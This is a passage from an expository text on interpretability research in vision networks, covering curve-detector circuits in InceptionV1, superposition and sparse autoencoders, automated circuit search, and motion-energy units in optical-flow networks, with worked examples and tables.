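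Olah made a stronger claim in a 2021 podcast interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He said that one can splice handwritten weights into a network in place of the part they explain. He said this in general terms and gave no figures for how well the altered network then works. Measuring that would require testing three versions of the network: the original, one with the curve units switched off and one with the handwritten units. If their accuracies were, say, 70%, 68% and 69%, the handwritten units would recover half of the accuracy lost by switching off the learned ones. The second version is needed because, if its accuracy were also 70%, a replacement that left accuracy at 70% would show only that the network can do without the curve units.

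### What rebuilding a mechanism proves

Geirhos and colleagues' theorem implies that a synthesised image of a curve leaves most of the unit's behaviour undetermined. A handwritten network gives a definite activation for every possible image, so it can turn out to be wrong on any of them. It failed with colour and texture, for example, and someone looking at a picture of a curve could not have discovered that their explanation was missing something.

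Where the handwritten network succeeds, it shows that the described steps are sufficient to detect curves. Inspecting the weights alone is less reliable, because a reader can easily see a pattern in a grid of 25 numbers and be wrong about what it would compute. But sufficiency doesn't prove that InceptionV1 uses the same steps, as the one-layer and two-layer edge filters in the first section showed. The evidence that it does comes from its learned weights, which have the curved arrangement and the rotations that the handwritten version uses.

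Olah and colleagues found nothing in the circuit that suggests a second cause of activation, but they acknowledge that their explanation leaves out many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. Small weights can matter when there are many of them. Suppose a unit has ten weights of 1 and a thousand weights of size 0.02, and every input is 1. The large weights contribute 10. If the small ones have random signs, they mostly cancel and typically contribute about 0.6, positive or negative. If they are all positive, they contribute 20, twice as much as the large ones.

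A handwritten network can't distinguish these cases because it omits the small weights. A researcher could distinguish them by taking the learned network, setting every weight that the explanation does not mention to zero, and repeating the tests on photographs. If unit 379 still responded to the same images, the small weights would not matter much for curve detection. If it no longer detected curves in textured images, the small weights would be a good place to look for what the handwritten version lacks.

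### Ten units out of ten thousand

Cammarata's team chose the curve units because they are a favourable case. Their stimulus depends mainly on two properties that are easy to draw. They are only a few layers from the pixels, and because of their symmetry, an explanation of one unit largely covers the others. Many units have none of these advantages. The family makes up about 0.1% of InceptionV1's units, and the circuit's 50,000 weights are less than 1% of the network's total. The interview describes the circuit as probably the largest that researchers had carefully understood by 2021.

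Another reason for caution is that the team expected to spend a week on the curve family and spent months. They reply that they had understood the basics at first glance, and that the remaining work mostly added detail. That is true of curves, but a first glance is most likely to be right for units of this kind. The months of testing confirmed it in only one case, which isn't enough to show how often judging by a first glance would fail on units that nobody has tested as thoroughly.

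The result refutes the claim that units beyond the first layer never detect what they appear to detect. It probably applies to other networks too, because Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, although they call their evidence for such similarities anecdotal. They also showed that later units in InceptionV1 use the curve detectors to build detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. These findings don't establish how much the final label depends on the curve units.

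The drawn-curve test starts to mislead just one layer further up, in mixed4a. On that test, unit 406 looks like a detector for upward-facing curves that also responds, for no obvious reason, at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, which accounts for the extra responses. Cammarata's team therefore thinks it is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, though they regard the choice between the two descriptions as partly a matter of judgement.

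## Units that respond to several things, and features spread over several units

The tops of cups and pans explain all three of unit 406's preferred angles, but many units seem to respond to several things with no common explanation. Unit 44 in InceptionV1's second layer appears to respond to brightness gradients at several orientations, to colour contrast and to edges, and Olah's team could not place it in any family. Such units, which researchers call polysemantic, make all four questions harder to answer. An activation of unit 44 doesn't indicate which of these things is in the image, a weight from it has no single meaning, and switching it off removes several functions at once.

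Looking for one feature per unit may be a mistake, because a network could represent a feature, such as a brightness gradient, by a pattern of activity across several units. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace this idea to work by Hinton and colleagues in 1986.

### Reading two units together

Suppose a brightness gradient adds 3 to the sums of two units, while colour contrast adds 3 to the first and subtracts 3 from the second. (These are sums before the rectifier.)

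| Patch | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Half their sum | Half their difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness gradient | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Colour contrast | 3 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A value of 3 in unit 1 could mean either feature, but the two units together distinguish them. Half their sum gives the strength of the gradient, and half their difference gives the strength of the colour contrast. Each feature is a direction in the space of the two units, (3, 3) for the gradient and (3, −3) for the colour contrast, and the next layer can compute the strength of either one with a pair of weights.

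*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar case to show that a polysemantic unit doesn't prove that a layer holds more features than it has units. If two units each respond to one feature and the code is rotated by 45°, both units respond to both features, but the two feature directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. Bau and colleagues had earlier applied random rotations to AlexNet's fifth layer and found that the learned units matched far more concepts than the rotated ones did. Training evidently tends to align features with single units to some extent, which raises the question of why it mixes features at all.

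### More features than units

The usual explanation for units that respond to several things is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Two units allow only two directions at right angles, but they can represent three features whose directions are 120° apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each unit's value by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction, adds the products and applies a rectifier.

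| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered exactly, because the rectifier removes the negative readings for the other two. Two features at once are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel completely. The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) makes the same point for real layers, where the directions can be almost at right angles and interfere much less than these three. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) requires the number of features active at once to be far smaller than the number of units, which must itself be far smaller than the total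 number of features. Photographs seem to meet this condition, since a small patch shows only a few of the things a network can recognise.

The best-known evidence comes from artificial cases. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained small networks with rectifiers and found that they store features in superposition under some conditions but not others, with an abrupt switch between the two. The paper cautions that it is very unclear what carries over to real networks, and it mentions no earlier unambiguous demonstration of features in superposition.

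### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions, a researcher has to find them without knowing in advance what they are. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that does this for one layer. Let x be the list of activations of all the layer's units at one position in the image. The autoencoder computes strengths fᵢ and uses them to rebuild x:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

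Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, and there are usually several times as many directions as units. Training adjusts wᵢ, cᵢ, dᵢ and b to minimise a loss with two parts:

|x − b − Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first part measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the total strength of the features. Olshausen and Field made the same trade-off in 1996 when they described patches of pixels with few patterns. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the penalty as a competition in which a feature's strength must improve the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty it adds.

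Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy every unit. In the first example, a brightness gradient gives (3, 3). Two directions that each copy one unit reconstruct it exactly with strengths of 3 and 3, a total of 6. A single direction halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71), also reconstructs it exactly, but with a strength of 4.24, so the penalty favours the gradient's own direction. If gradients and colour contrast always occurred together, however, the sums would always be (6, 0). A copy of unit 1 would then need a strength of 6, while the two separate features would need a total of 8.49, so the penalty would favour the copy. The autoencoder therefore finds features that vary separately in its training data, which are not necessarily the ones the network uses separately.

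The sparsity weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. If only one feature is present, at strength s, the best value of f minimises (s − f)² + λf, which gives f = s − λ/2, or 0 if that is negative. With λ = 2, a feature of strength 10 is recorded as 9 and one of strength 0.8 is recorded as 0. A larger λ therefore leaves fewer features in the description of each patch but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

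### InceptionV1's first five layers again

Gorton applied this method to the layers that Olah's team had surveyed by hand. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* took activations from ten positions in each ImageNet training photograph, favouring positions with strong activity, and trained each autoencoder on 5 billion activations. The number of directions per unit ranged from two in the first layer to eight in the fourth and fifth, and λ also differed between layers.

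In the second layer, one feature responds fairly cleanly to a brightness gradient. Unit 44, the one the survey could not classify, contributes most to it. The autoencoder divides that unit among features for gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. Someone going through the layer unit by unit would have missed this gradient detector.

Gorton judged this feature from its synthesised image and from photographs sampled at ten levels of activation, which is better than looking only at the photographs that activate it most. Gorton used drawn test patterns for curves but not for gradients, so it is unclear whether the feature responds only to gradients or also to edges, as the filter [−1, 0, 1] does.

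A unit in mixed3b that detects boundaries with fur on one side gave a similar result. The autoencoder seems to separate it into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one at the same orientation.

The curve features have the strongest support, because Gorton repeated the test that Cammarata's team had run with drawn curves, using a range of orientations and radii. Some features closely match the known curve units. Others fill several gaps in the family by responding at orientations where no curve unit had been found. The autoencoder was never trained to pass this test, so the result doesn't depend on the autoencoder's own measures of success.

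Another unit in mixed3b responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of λ. As λ rose, the highest activation of the double-curve feature fell and the highest activations of the two single-curve features rose.

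The penalty may explain the trend. If the left curve excites one unit of its own plus the shared unit, (1, 0, 1), and the right curve gives (0, 1, 1), then describing the left curve as "own unit plus shared unit" takes a total strength of 2, while a single direction for the whole pattern takes 1.41. A larger λ gives that difference more weight. The trend fits Gorton's suspicion, but it would also appear if later layers used the double-curve signal directly. Checking which directions the next layer's weights read would help to decide between the two explanations.

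Gorton calls the paper a very early report. It presents examples that Gorton thinks are typical, but it doesn't show this systematically. It also doesn't report how many of the features make sense, or how many of the survey's unclassified units they explain.

### How far the features depend on the settings

The double-curve unit raises the objection that, if changing λ changes the features, it isn't clear which of them belong to the network and which to the autoencoder. There may be no correct number of curve features. *Structuring Sparsity* found one group of directions that covers every orientation, and an autoencoder with more directions could presumably divide the orientations more finely.

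In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared features with concepts that people had marked in images. For two image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, larger dictionaries (sets of directions) could make the features respond less appropriately when the researchers altered a marked attribute.

The type of autoencoder matters too. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained three types on three vision transformers. To score a feature, they had one model caption the patches of photographs and a language model describe, from captions and activations, what the feature responds to. The language model then used this description to predict the feature's activations in other photographs, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real values. These are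 the averages for a set of 100 ImageNet classes:

| Type of autoencoder | DINOv2 | ViT | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength, as above | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| TopK (keeps only the strongest few features) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Matching pursuit (picks features one after another) | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

All nine autoencoders reproduced at least 89% of the variance in the activations, so good reconstruction is a poor indicator of whether people can make sense of the features. Matching pursuit ranks last on all three networks by an established measure of how uniform a feature's images are. The autoencoder types also differed in sparsity, with about half of all features active at once in the first type and under 1% in the third, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the type. The evidence for a link to human judgement is also limited, because it comes from 14 images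 and two features, and the correlation of 0.62 has a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

Retraining an autoencoder with identical settings can produce different features. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders four times on the same data, changing only the random seed. They matched the feature directions from two runs as closely as possible and averaged the cosine of the angle between matched directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. For a TopK autoencoder on DINOv2, the average was about 0.5. As a first approximation, they interpreted this as half the features returning and half being new. The average would also be 0.5 if every direction were 60° from its match, which would be worse because no direction would have returned exactly.

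Their remedy is to require every direction to be a weighted average of real activations, and the runs then agreed much better. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, trace the agreement to something else. The new method started every run from the same set of directions, so the runs agreed perfectly before training began. They gave an ordinary autoencoder that same start and compared distances between runs (1 minus the average cosine) on DINOv2:

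| Autoencoder | Distance between two runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 |
| With the new requirement, shared start | 0.243 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 |

The ordinary autoencoder with a shared start was the most stable of the three, so the requirement wasn't needed and may have done harm. Brzozowski and Chung used photographs of a single class, rabbits, and tried no other settings. Their distinction still holds. Agreement between runs is evidence about the network only if the runs start apart and grow closer during training. Ordinary autoencoders did so in a small language model, where the distance between them, measured slightly differently, fell to about 0.17. Some of what an autoencoder finds therefore seems to come from the data rather than the seed.

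Stable features could still be uninformative. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using an approach similar to Adebayo and colleagues' randomised networks. They fixed either the directions or the pattern of activations at random values and trained only the rest. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When the researchers used features to edit a network's behaviour, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. Good results on common measures are evidently not enough to show that an autoencoder has learned much. Gorton's drawn curves are a better test, though they would be more convincing next to the same plots for random mixtures of mixed3b's units, because a mixture of two neighbouring curve units might also peak at an orientation between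 them.

### Later layers and other convolutional networks

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, applied sparse autoencoders to the next five layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. These autoencoders keep the 32 strongest features at each position and set the rest to zero, so the number of features to keep has to be chosen instead of λ. They also covered whole layers, whereas Gorton's covered only the units with one filter size in mixed3a and mixed3b and could have missed features spread over several sizes.

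Bozoukov also traced connections by removing a feature's pattern and finding which feature in the next layer changed most. For example, a feature for animals facing left and another for animals facing right both feed a feature for animal faces, which in turn feeds features for fluffy white dogs and for dogs' legs. This resembles the circuit for left-facing and right-facing dog heads that Olah's team described in units. Like Olah's team, Bozoukov gives examples rather than a count.

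Testing whether the network's answer depends on such features requires an intervention. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, to tell aircraft types apart, then suppressed selected features from its last stage. After comparing the class scores and the network's confidence before and after suppression, Sharma described the features as relevant to the classes but only partly interpretable, and some were still polysemantic.

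### Searching for circuits automatically

Cammarata's team needed months to trace one family of units, so researchers have tried to automate the work. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, first reduce a photograph to the few pixels that preserve the network's prediction. They then keep the most active units in each layer of networks such as ResNet-18 and score each connection as the sum of its absolute weights times the activity of its source unit. The score is quick to compute but ignores the signs of the weights. A connection with weights 1 and −1 contributes nothing over a uniform region, yet it scores as high as one with two weights of 1. The results are mostly pictures of circuits for single photographs.

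More often, a search starts from a set of photographs of one class. It ranks the units in each layer by their relevance to that class, keeps the top fraction and sets the others to zero. If the remaining network still recognises the class, the units that are left count as its circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, point out that swapping a few photographs for equally good ones can change the result substantially. Their remedy repeats the search on 1,000 random subsets, each of which drops every photograph with probability p = 0.6, and keeps only units that the search selects in more than a share τ = 0.95 of cases. They prove, with 99.9% confidence, that these units stay in the circuit after any r changes to the set of photographs, where r is the whole-number part of

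log(1.5 − τ) / log p

With their settings the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one photograph. To cover five changes at the same τ, they would have to drop about 89% of the photographs each time, which works only with large sets.

The stable circuits are also smaller and more accurate. The table shows ResNet-101's accuracy for 100 classes at the circuit size that gave the best result. The figures in brackets are the share of units kept. ImageNet-A is a collection of especially difficult photographs.

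| Photographs | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |

A third of the network can score higher than the whole because each circuit's accuracy counts only photographs of its own class. A crocodile circuit that made the network answer "crocodile" for every image would score 100%. Removing the units that support other classes makes the network more likely to choose the circuit's own class.

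The second row also shows that a stable circuit can be unfaithful to the full network. The full network gets 7% of these photographs right, so a circuit that gets 94% right can't describe what the full network does with them. Anani and colleagues attribute the gain to dropping misleading cues. For the class "digital watch", for example, the units their method leaves out respond mostly to hands and wrists. But if the full network partly relies on wrists to recognise watches, an accurate account of it has to include those units.

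Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, define faithfulness as

M(full network) − M(circuit) ≤ ε

where M is a measure of performance, such as accuracy, and ε a small tolerance. A circuit that does much better than the network also satisfies this condition. To test whether a circuit behaves like the network, one would have to limit the difference in both directions, and preferably compare the answers image by image, mistakes included.

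Their own search works on connections in vision transformers instead of whole units. This difference matters for polysemantic units in any network. If a unit responds to both fur and grass, a circuit made of units must keep both signals or lose both, but a circuit made of connections can keep the unit's link to a dog detector and drop its link to a meadow detector. In a convolutional network, each such connection is the slice of weights between two units.

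Żukowska and colleagues also avoid setting anything to zero. They make a second copy of each photograph, with the object cut out and the hole filled in plausibly. Then, one connection at a time, they replace the signal with its value for that copy, and discard the connection if the score for the right class barely changes. Their circuits are up to ten times sparser than those from earlier methods. They also helped CLIP to classify images by their visual content by suppressing the circuit that carries the influence of misleading text written on an image.

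When a network does the same job twice, as with the two interchangeable edge detectors in the first section, the circuit found by testing connections one after another can depend on the order of the tests. The search can discard the connection from whichever detector it tests first and must then keep the connection from the other. Testing them in the opposite order would give a different circuit that is just as faithful.

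## Motion detectors in networks trained to measure motion

The units described so far detect features of still images, and researchers often had to guess which features. For motion, they can compare a network's units with a specific model, because vision scientists worked out in the 1980s how a few filters can detect direction and speed. But a unit can resemble the model's filters even when the rest of the network uses its output differently than the model does.

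### Motion as a slant in space and time

Suppose the edge from the first section moves one pixel to the right in every frame. If we write each frame below the previous one, we get a picture in which position runs across and time runs down.

| Frame | Pixels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 90, 90, 90 |
| 2 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 90, 90 |
| 3 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 90 |

If the same row of pixels from successive frames is stacked from top to bottom, an edge moving sideways appears as a diagonal border between dark and bright. The border would be vertical for a stationary edge and flatter for a faster one. An edge filter whose weights extend over several frames can therefore detect motion the same way an ordinary edge filter detects orientation.

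Stripes make the relation exact. If a pattern has fₓ stripes per pixel and moves to the right at u pixels per frame, the number of cycles from dark to light and back that each pixel goes through per frame is

fₜ = u fₓ

Stripes that repeat every 4 pixels have fₓ = 0.25, and stripes that repeat every 20 pixels have fₓ = 0.05. If both move one pixel per frame, they flicker at 0.25 and 0.05 cycles per frame. On a graph of fₜ against fₓ, these two points lie on a line through the origin with a slope of 1. Any pattern is a sum of stripes, so all the energy of a pattern moving at speed u lies on the line with slope u. For two-dimensional images, the line becomes a plane,

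fₜ = u fₓ + v fᵧ

where v is the vertical speed and fᵧ the number of stripes per pixel down the image. The tilt of the plane gives the direction and speed.

A single set of stripes supplies only one point, and many planes pass through that point and the origin. This is the aperture problem, and stripes at a second orientation solve it. For example, vertical stripes with fₓ = 0.1 that flicker at 0.1 cycles per frame give u = 1, and horizontal stripes with fᵧ = 0.1 that flicker at 0.2 give v = 2. Teney and Hebert (2016) point out in *Learning to Extract Motion from Videos in Convolutional Neural Networks* that two transparent patterns sliding over each other lie on two different planes. A bank of filters can therefore register both motions at the same place, while an optical-flow map stores only one per pixel.

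### The motion-energy model

Like a single Gabor filter on a still image, a single filter of this kind responds more or less strongly depending on where the stripes happen to be. The motion-energy model, which Adelson and Bergen proposed in 1985, removes this dependence with two filters, A and B. Both have the same slant in space and time, but their stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. The model squares the two responses and adds them:

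E = (A · I)² + (B · I)²

where A · I is the sum of the products of A's weights and the pixel values in all frames. As the stripes slide, one response varies as cos φ and the other as sin φ, and cos² φ + sin² φ is always 1.

With two frames and stripes that repeat every four pixels, A can have the weights 1, 0, −1, 0 in the first frame and 0, 1, 0, −1 in the second. B then has the weights 0, 1, 0, −1 in the first frame and −1, 0, 1, 0 in the second. The pixel values in the table are differences from the average brightness.

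| Stripes | First frame | Second frame | A | B | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving right | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, −1 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Moving right from another starting point | 0, 1, 0, −1 | −1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Moving left | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0, −1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standing still | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1, 0, −1, 0 | 2 | −2 | 8 |

The energy is 16 for rightward motion, wherever the stripes start, and 0 for leftward motion. Like the crude direction-selective unit in the first section, the filters also respond to still stripes, giving an energy of 8. One fix is to subtract the energy of a mirror-image pair of filters for leftward motion, which is also 8 for still stripes, leaving 0. Another is to extend the same filters over four frames, so that their responses to still stripes cancel.

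InceptionV1's complex Gabor units combine filters in a similar way, which makes them insensitive to small shifts, but they work on a single image and use rectifiers instead of squaring.

### A network built around the model

Teney and Hebert designed a network to follow this scheme. It first evens out local brightness and contrast, then applies learned filters that extend over several frames, typically three. Training doesn't guarantee that the filters come in pairs a quarter-cycle apart, so the network approximates the effect of such pairs in two steps. It squares each response, which makes a dark-to-light edge count the same as a light-to-dark one, then keeps the largest value in a small neighbourhood, which covers smaller shifts. Later steps divide by the total response over all orientations, combine neighbouring positions and convert the result into a flow vector for each pixel. The design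 also forces the filters for different directions to be rotated copies of each other.

So much of the network was fixed in advance that it had few weights to learn, and eight short video sequences were enough to train it. It did about as well as classical methods on Middlebury, a standard test with mostly small motions, but worse than the best methods on Sintel, an animated film with much larger ones.

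The first-layer filters mostly respond to moving patterns. This is weak evidence that training tends to discover motion energy, because Teney and Hebert built the squaring, the pooling and the rotated copies of the filters into the network. Better evidence comes from a later step, where classical models blur the responses with a fixed round filter but this network learned its own filters. They turned out similar to the classical one, though slightly elongated and with some interaction between different directions.

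### Filters that resemble the classical ones

In *Optical Flow Estimation using a Spatial Pyramid Network* (2017), Ranjan and Black let training determine the filters but simplified the task. Their network, SPyNet, starts with two frames shrunk to 24 by 32 pixels, so a movement of 16 pixels in the full image becomes a movement of one pixel. A small network estimates the motion at this scale. The program then doubles the resolution, uses the estimate to shift the second frame back towards the first, and has another small network estimate the remaining motion. SPyNet uses five of these networks, one for each resolution, so none has to deal with large movements.

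Ranjan and Black trained SPyNet on Flying Chairs, a set of computer-generated image pairs in which chairs move across photographs and the correct flow is known. They displayed each first-layer filter as two images, one for each frame, and a third for the difference between them. Many of the filters resemble Gabor functions or smoothed versions of [−1, 0, 1], at various sizes and orientations, and the difference images show a clear change from one frame to the next.

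Ranjan and Black compared their network's filters with those of FlowNet, the first deep network trained to compute optical flow directly from pairs of images. FlowNet had learned from the same images of chairs, but its first-layer filters looked more random. They suspect this is because FlowNet has to handle large movements in a single step. If an object moves 20 pixels, a window of 7 by 7 pixels covers one part of the scene in the first frame and an unrelated part in the second, so no filter of that size can detect the motion. If they are right, the familiar filters appear only when movements are small enough to fit within the first layer's windows.

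Ranjan and Black judged the resemblance by eye, and even a perfect resemblance would not show how the network uses the filters. The flow equation from the first section, Iₓu + Iᵧv + Iₜ = 0, also requires filters that measure change across the image and over time. A network that solved this equation could therefore have much the same first layer as one that computed motion energy, but the two methods use the filters' outputs differently. For the moving brightness gradient in the first section, the equation gave a speed of 10/10 = 1. Doubling the contrast gives 20/20, the same speed, but quadruples the motion energy unless a later step divides out the increase. Recording the second layer's responses while varying the contrast would help to distinguish the two methods.

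### Showing moving waves to FlowNet

De Jong, Paredes-Vallés and de Croon (2020) studied FlowNet more thoroughly in *How Do Neural Networks Estimate Optical Flow?* They examined FlowNetS, the simpler of its two versions, which stacks two frames and passes them through six stages of convolution. The last stage has 1,024 units, each with a receptive field of 383 by 383 pixels. A weighted sum of their activations gives a coarse flow map, which further layers refine. The researchers retrained a slightly simplified copy, whose flow vectors were off by 3.10 pixels on average on Flying Chairs, compared with 2.71 for the original.

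They decided against synthesised images because the usual remedies for noise would interfere with the measurement. Shifting or rotating the image between steps, for example, changes the motion itself. Instead they borrowed a method from studies of the visual cortex and showed the network moving striped waves. They varied the width of the stripes, their direction, their flicker rate and their starting position, which makes about 3.3 million combinations. For each unit, they found the wave with the strongest response and then fitted the formula

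r = max(0, K(g · s) + b)

where s is the wave, g a Gabor function that extends over both frames, K a scaling factor and b a bias.

Of the 1,024 units, 592 responded to at least one wave. The formula fitted most of these well, but the fit was much worse in the early stages. The error in the table is the squared difference between the unit's response and the formula's value, summed over the test waves and divided by the square of the unit's strongest response.

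| Stage | Units that responded | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 of 64 | 4.71 |
| 2 | 62 of 128 | 3.37 |
| 3 | 234 of 256 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 408 of 512 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 372 of 512 | 1.42 |
| 6 | 592 of 1,024 | 1.65 |

This agrees with Ranjan and Black's explanation. FlowNetS develops Gabor-like motion units, but not in its first layer. They appear only in stages where the receptive field is large enough to contain the object in both frames.

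Many units in the last stage preferred dark and bright bands about 200 pixels wide. That is close to both the average size of a chair in the training images and half the receptive field, which is 192 pixels, so de Jong and colleagues could not tell which explains the preference. Retraining the network on smaller chairs would show whether the preferred width changes with chair size.

### Translation, dilation, rotation and occlusion

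A good fit doesn't prove that a unit detects translation, in which the whole pattern moves in one direction. De Jong and colleagues calculated how ideal detectors for other motions would respond to the same waves. A detector for dilation, in which the pattern expands from its centre, would look like a translation detector, and a rotation detector would look like a filter for stationary stripes.

De Jong and colleagues therefore tested the units again with expanding and rotating waves. About 15% of the active units responded more strongly to expanding waves than to any translating wave, and about 45% responded more strongly to rotating waves. The researchers did not sort the units into types, since one unit can respond to a mixture of motions. They also cautioned that the 45% figure may be too high, because a rotating wave moves fastest at the edge of the receptive field, and this speed could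 raise the response of a unit with no preference for rotation.

The evidence for occlusion detectors is the most indirect. When one object slides in front of another, two motions meet at a border. A few units had two separate response peaks, for waves with different directions and speeds, as a detector for such borders should. But a unit that adds up two ordinary motion filters would also have two peaks, and de Jong and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the two kinds of unit. Test clips of two moving textures, some with a border between them and some with one laid transparently over the other, might distinguish them.

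The fitted formulas were also checked on 500 image pairs from Flying Chairs. The average error was 8% of a unit's maximum response, and the 432 silent units stayed silent. The 8% is hard to judge without a baseline. If a unit's average response is also 8% of its maximum, a formula that always predicted zero would have the same error. The images also came from the training set, so the check doesn't show whether the formulas hold for unfamiliar scenes.

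In another experiment, De Jong and colleagues trained two more versions of the network with smaller filters in the last stage, which reduced the receptive field from 383 pixels to 255 and 191. They showed all three networks a bar that moved 64 pixels diagonally. The larger the receptive field, the larger the bar could be before the network misjudged its motion, as expected from the aperture problem. The refining layers helped a little by spreading the motion measured at the bar's edges towards its middle.

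### MotionNet and the errors people make

A network could measure motion correctly in many ways, so its errors may reveal more about its method than its correct answers do. Rideaux and Welchman (2020), in *But Still It Moves*, trained a small network, MotionNet, and compared its errors with those of people. Each input was six frames of a grey photograph moving behind a window of 32 by 32 pixels, in one of eight directions and at one of eight speeds. The first layer had 128 filters, each covering 6 by 6 pixels and six frames, and the second had one unit for each of the 64 combinations of direction and speed. They call the layers V1 and MT after two areas of the visual cortex, of which MT specialises in motion.

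MotionNet classified about 80% of new sequences correctly, where guessing would give 1.56%. Its filters started as noise and became Gabor functions that extend over time. More of them preferred horizontal and vertical motion than diagonal motion, although all eight directions were equally common in training. When Rideaux and Welchman trained a network on the same training photographs rotated by 45°, it preferred diagonal motion, and a network trained on moving dots had no preference. The preference therefore comes from the many horizontal and vertical edges in photographs.

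The network also made several of the errors that people make. For example, it classified the stripes on a rotating barber's pole as moving upwards, and it underestimated the speed of faint stripes. MotionNet made the second error even though all speeds were equally common in its training data. A popular explanation for the same error in people is that they expect slow motion, because most things around them hardly move, and rely on this expectation when a pattern is hard to see.

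Rideaux and Welchman traced the network's underestimates of speed at low contrast to its biases, which were higher in units for slow motion. For example, if a unit for fast motion has a bias of 0 and a unit for slow motion has a bias of 1, fast stripes might add 10 to the first and 8 to the second. At full contrast, the fast unit then has the higher total, 10 to 9. At a fifth of the contrast, the inputs shrink to 2 and 1.6 but the biases don't change, so the slow unit has the higher total, 2.6 to 2.

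Training could produce such biases because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike. A window that moves slowly across a photograph takes in little new of the image, so its pixel values vary less over the six frames. Speed and contrast had a correlation of 0.19 in 5,000 sequences, so low contrast was weak evidence of slow motion. The researchers tested this explanation by changing the training set.

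| Training sequences | Estimated speed at low contrast |
|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs, all speeds equally common | too slow |
| Contrast raised for slow sequences and lowered for fast ones | too fast |
| More slow sequences than fast ones | too slow |
| More fast sequences than slow ones | too slow |

Reversing the relation between speed and contrast reversed MotionNet's error, while changing how often each speed occurred did not. This is strong evidence that the relation between speed and contrast causes the error in MotionNet. The evidence that people make the error for the same reason is weaker. Eight participants judged faint stripes to be slower than they were, but showed no significant bias when the stripes were hard to judge because their speed varied from frame to frame. A general expectation of slow motion should have affected both cases, though a small effect could have gone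 unnoticed with so few participants.

The contrast error also distinguishes MotionNet from the motion-energy model. According to Rideaux and Welchman, the original model reacts to contrast far more strongly than people do, while a later version divides out contrast almost completely, so it does not reproduce the human error. MotionNet has filters like the model's, but it rectifies their responses instead of squaring them, and its second layer works mainly by inhibition. An earlier theory of the brain assumed that V1 cells most strongly excite the MT cells that prefer the same direction. In MotionNet, a first-layer unit's preferred direction predicted which second-layer units it suppresses better than it predicted which ones it excites. Pairing units by preferred direction would therefore have given the wrong idea of how the second layer works.

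### Reverse-phi displays

If dots move to the right but change from white to black between frames, people see them move to the left, an illusion called reverse-phi. Rideaux and Welchman (2021), in *Exploring and explaining properties of motion processing in biological brains*, tested it on a new version of MotionNet that outputs horizontal and vertical speeds instead of 64 categories. Units in both layers reversed their preferred direction, as cells in V1 and MT of macaque monkeys do.

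The table for the motion-energy model shows why. For stripes moving right, reversing the contrast of the second frame turns 0, 1, 0, −1 into 0, −1, 0, 1, which is the second frame for stripes moving left. The reversal occurs in any unit that adds up weighted pixels from both frames and prefers one direction, even without squaring or a pair of filters, because changing the sign of the second frame changes the sign of that frame's contribution. Reverse-phi is evidence that the network filters raw pixels across frames, but it doesn't show that the network computes motion energy.

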